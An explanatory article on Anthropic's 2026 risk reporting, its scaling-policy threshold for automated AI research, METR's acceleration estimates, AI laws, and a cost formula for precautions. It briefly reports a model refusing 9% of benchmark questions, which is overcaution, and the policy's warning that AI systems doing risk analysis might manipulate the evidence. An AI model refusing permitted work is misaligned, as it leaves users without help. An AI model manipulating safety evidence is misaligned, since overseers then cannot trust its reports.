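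The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap in one of its precautions, the classifiers that detect dangerous requests, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Withholding a model from the public does little to limit automated research, because the developer can still use it internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly.

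### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that:

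- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities";
- the doubling holds against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling;
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

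Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain, so a year at double the rate must also produce an 81-fold gain. That takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

The choice of baseline affects whether Anthropic has met the condition. Anthropic's earlier pace on Epoch AI's public index was 12.9 points a year, so doubling it would require 25.8 points a year. The pace up to Claude Fable 5 was 22.4. On Anthropic's own index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, but a factor of two is well inside the interval around that estimate, so the scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic has met the condition.

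Anthropic's position changed quickly. In an August report, it wrote that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

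On 2 November Anthropic wrote in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, after METR published its study, Cotra concluded from the study and the policy that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra had not seen the evidence Anthropic redacted.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

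Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but for different reasons. Cotra thinks the doubling has already happened, a claim outsiders could check with enough data. Anthropic based its decision on forecasts and has not published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, so the prospectus may be more cautious than a research report.

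Assessors have good reason to count forecasts as evidence, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them and a developer that waits for a clear trend will act late. In the November filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans under the policy include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them on its own.

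Its policy also warns that, at this stage, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Having an AI model check the assessment would not remove that problem, because the checker might be unreliable in the same way.

### What the law secures

Until recently, assessors could see private evidence only if a company offered it. Chan and Huamani report that most information about AI's risks has come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

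European law now goes furthest towards independent testing. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover companies' internal testing because of an exemption for research.

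US state laws give outsiders more documents than access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

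### False alarms and missed abilities

How much evidence a developer should demand depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose precautions cost *F* if the model turns out to be harmless, and missing a real ability costs *M*. If the chance that the model has the ability is *p*, the expected cost of needless precautions is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Assuming the precautions work, they are worth taking when

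*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If missing an ability is as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 50%. If missing it is 20 times as bad, the developer should act at about 5%. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could show only whether each thought the chance was below 50%, so it suited a decision in which missing the ability was no worse than a false alarm. METR's proposed 1% answer would suit a decision in which missing it was about 99 times as bad.

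One reason to demand more evidence before taking precautions is that they can make a model less useful, as when Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Pausing development has much greater drawbacks. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier.

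Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, partly because of its competitors. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, apparently by an employee, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

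One reason to act on less evidence is that, if AI is already speeding up AI research, waiting for proof leaves less time to respond. Another is that a developer has a commercial interest in deciding that a worrying result does not count. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to honour it anyway. Mowshowitz also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold, though that is little help with an ability whose danger is not obvious.

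The formula suggests a compromise, because *F* differs greatly between precautions. Keeping better logs or commissioning an outside review costs little, so a small chance of danger is enough to justify it. Halting development costs far more, so it needs a stronger case. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder measures.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company using a graded response has kept its commitments. With a fixed rule to stop, they can at least see whether the company stopped. Developers could make a graded response easier to check by publishing in advance what evidence would trigger each measure and letting an outside reviewer decide when that evidence exists.
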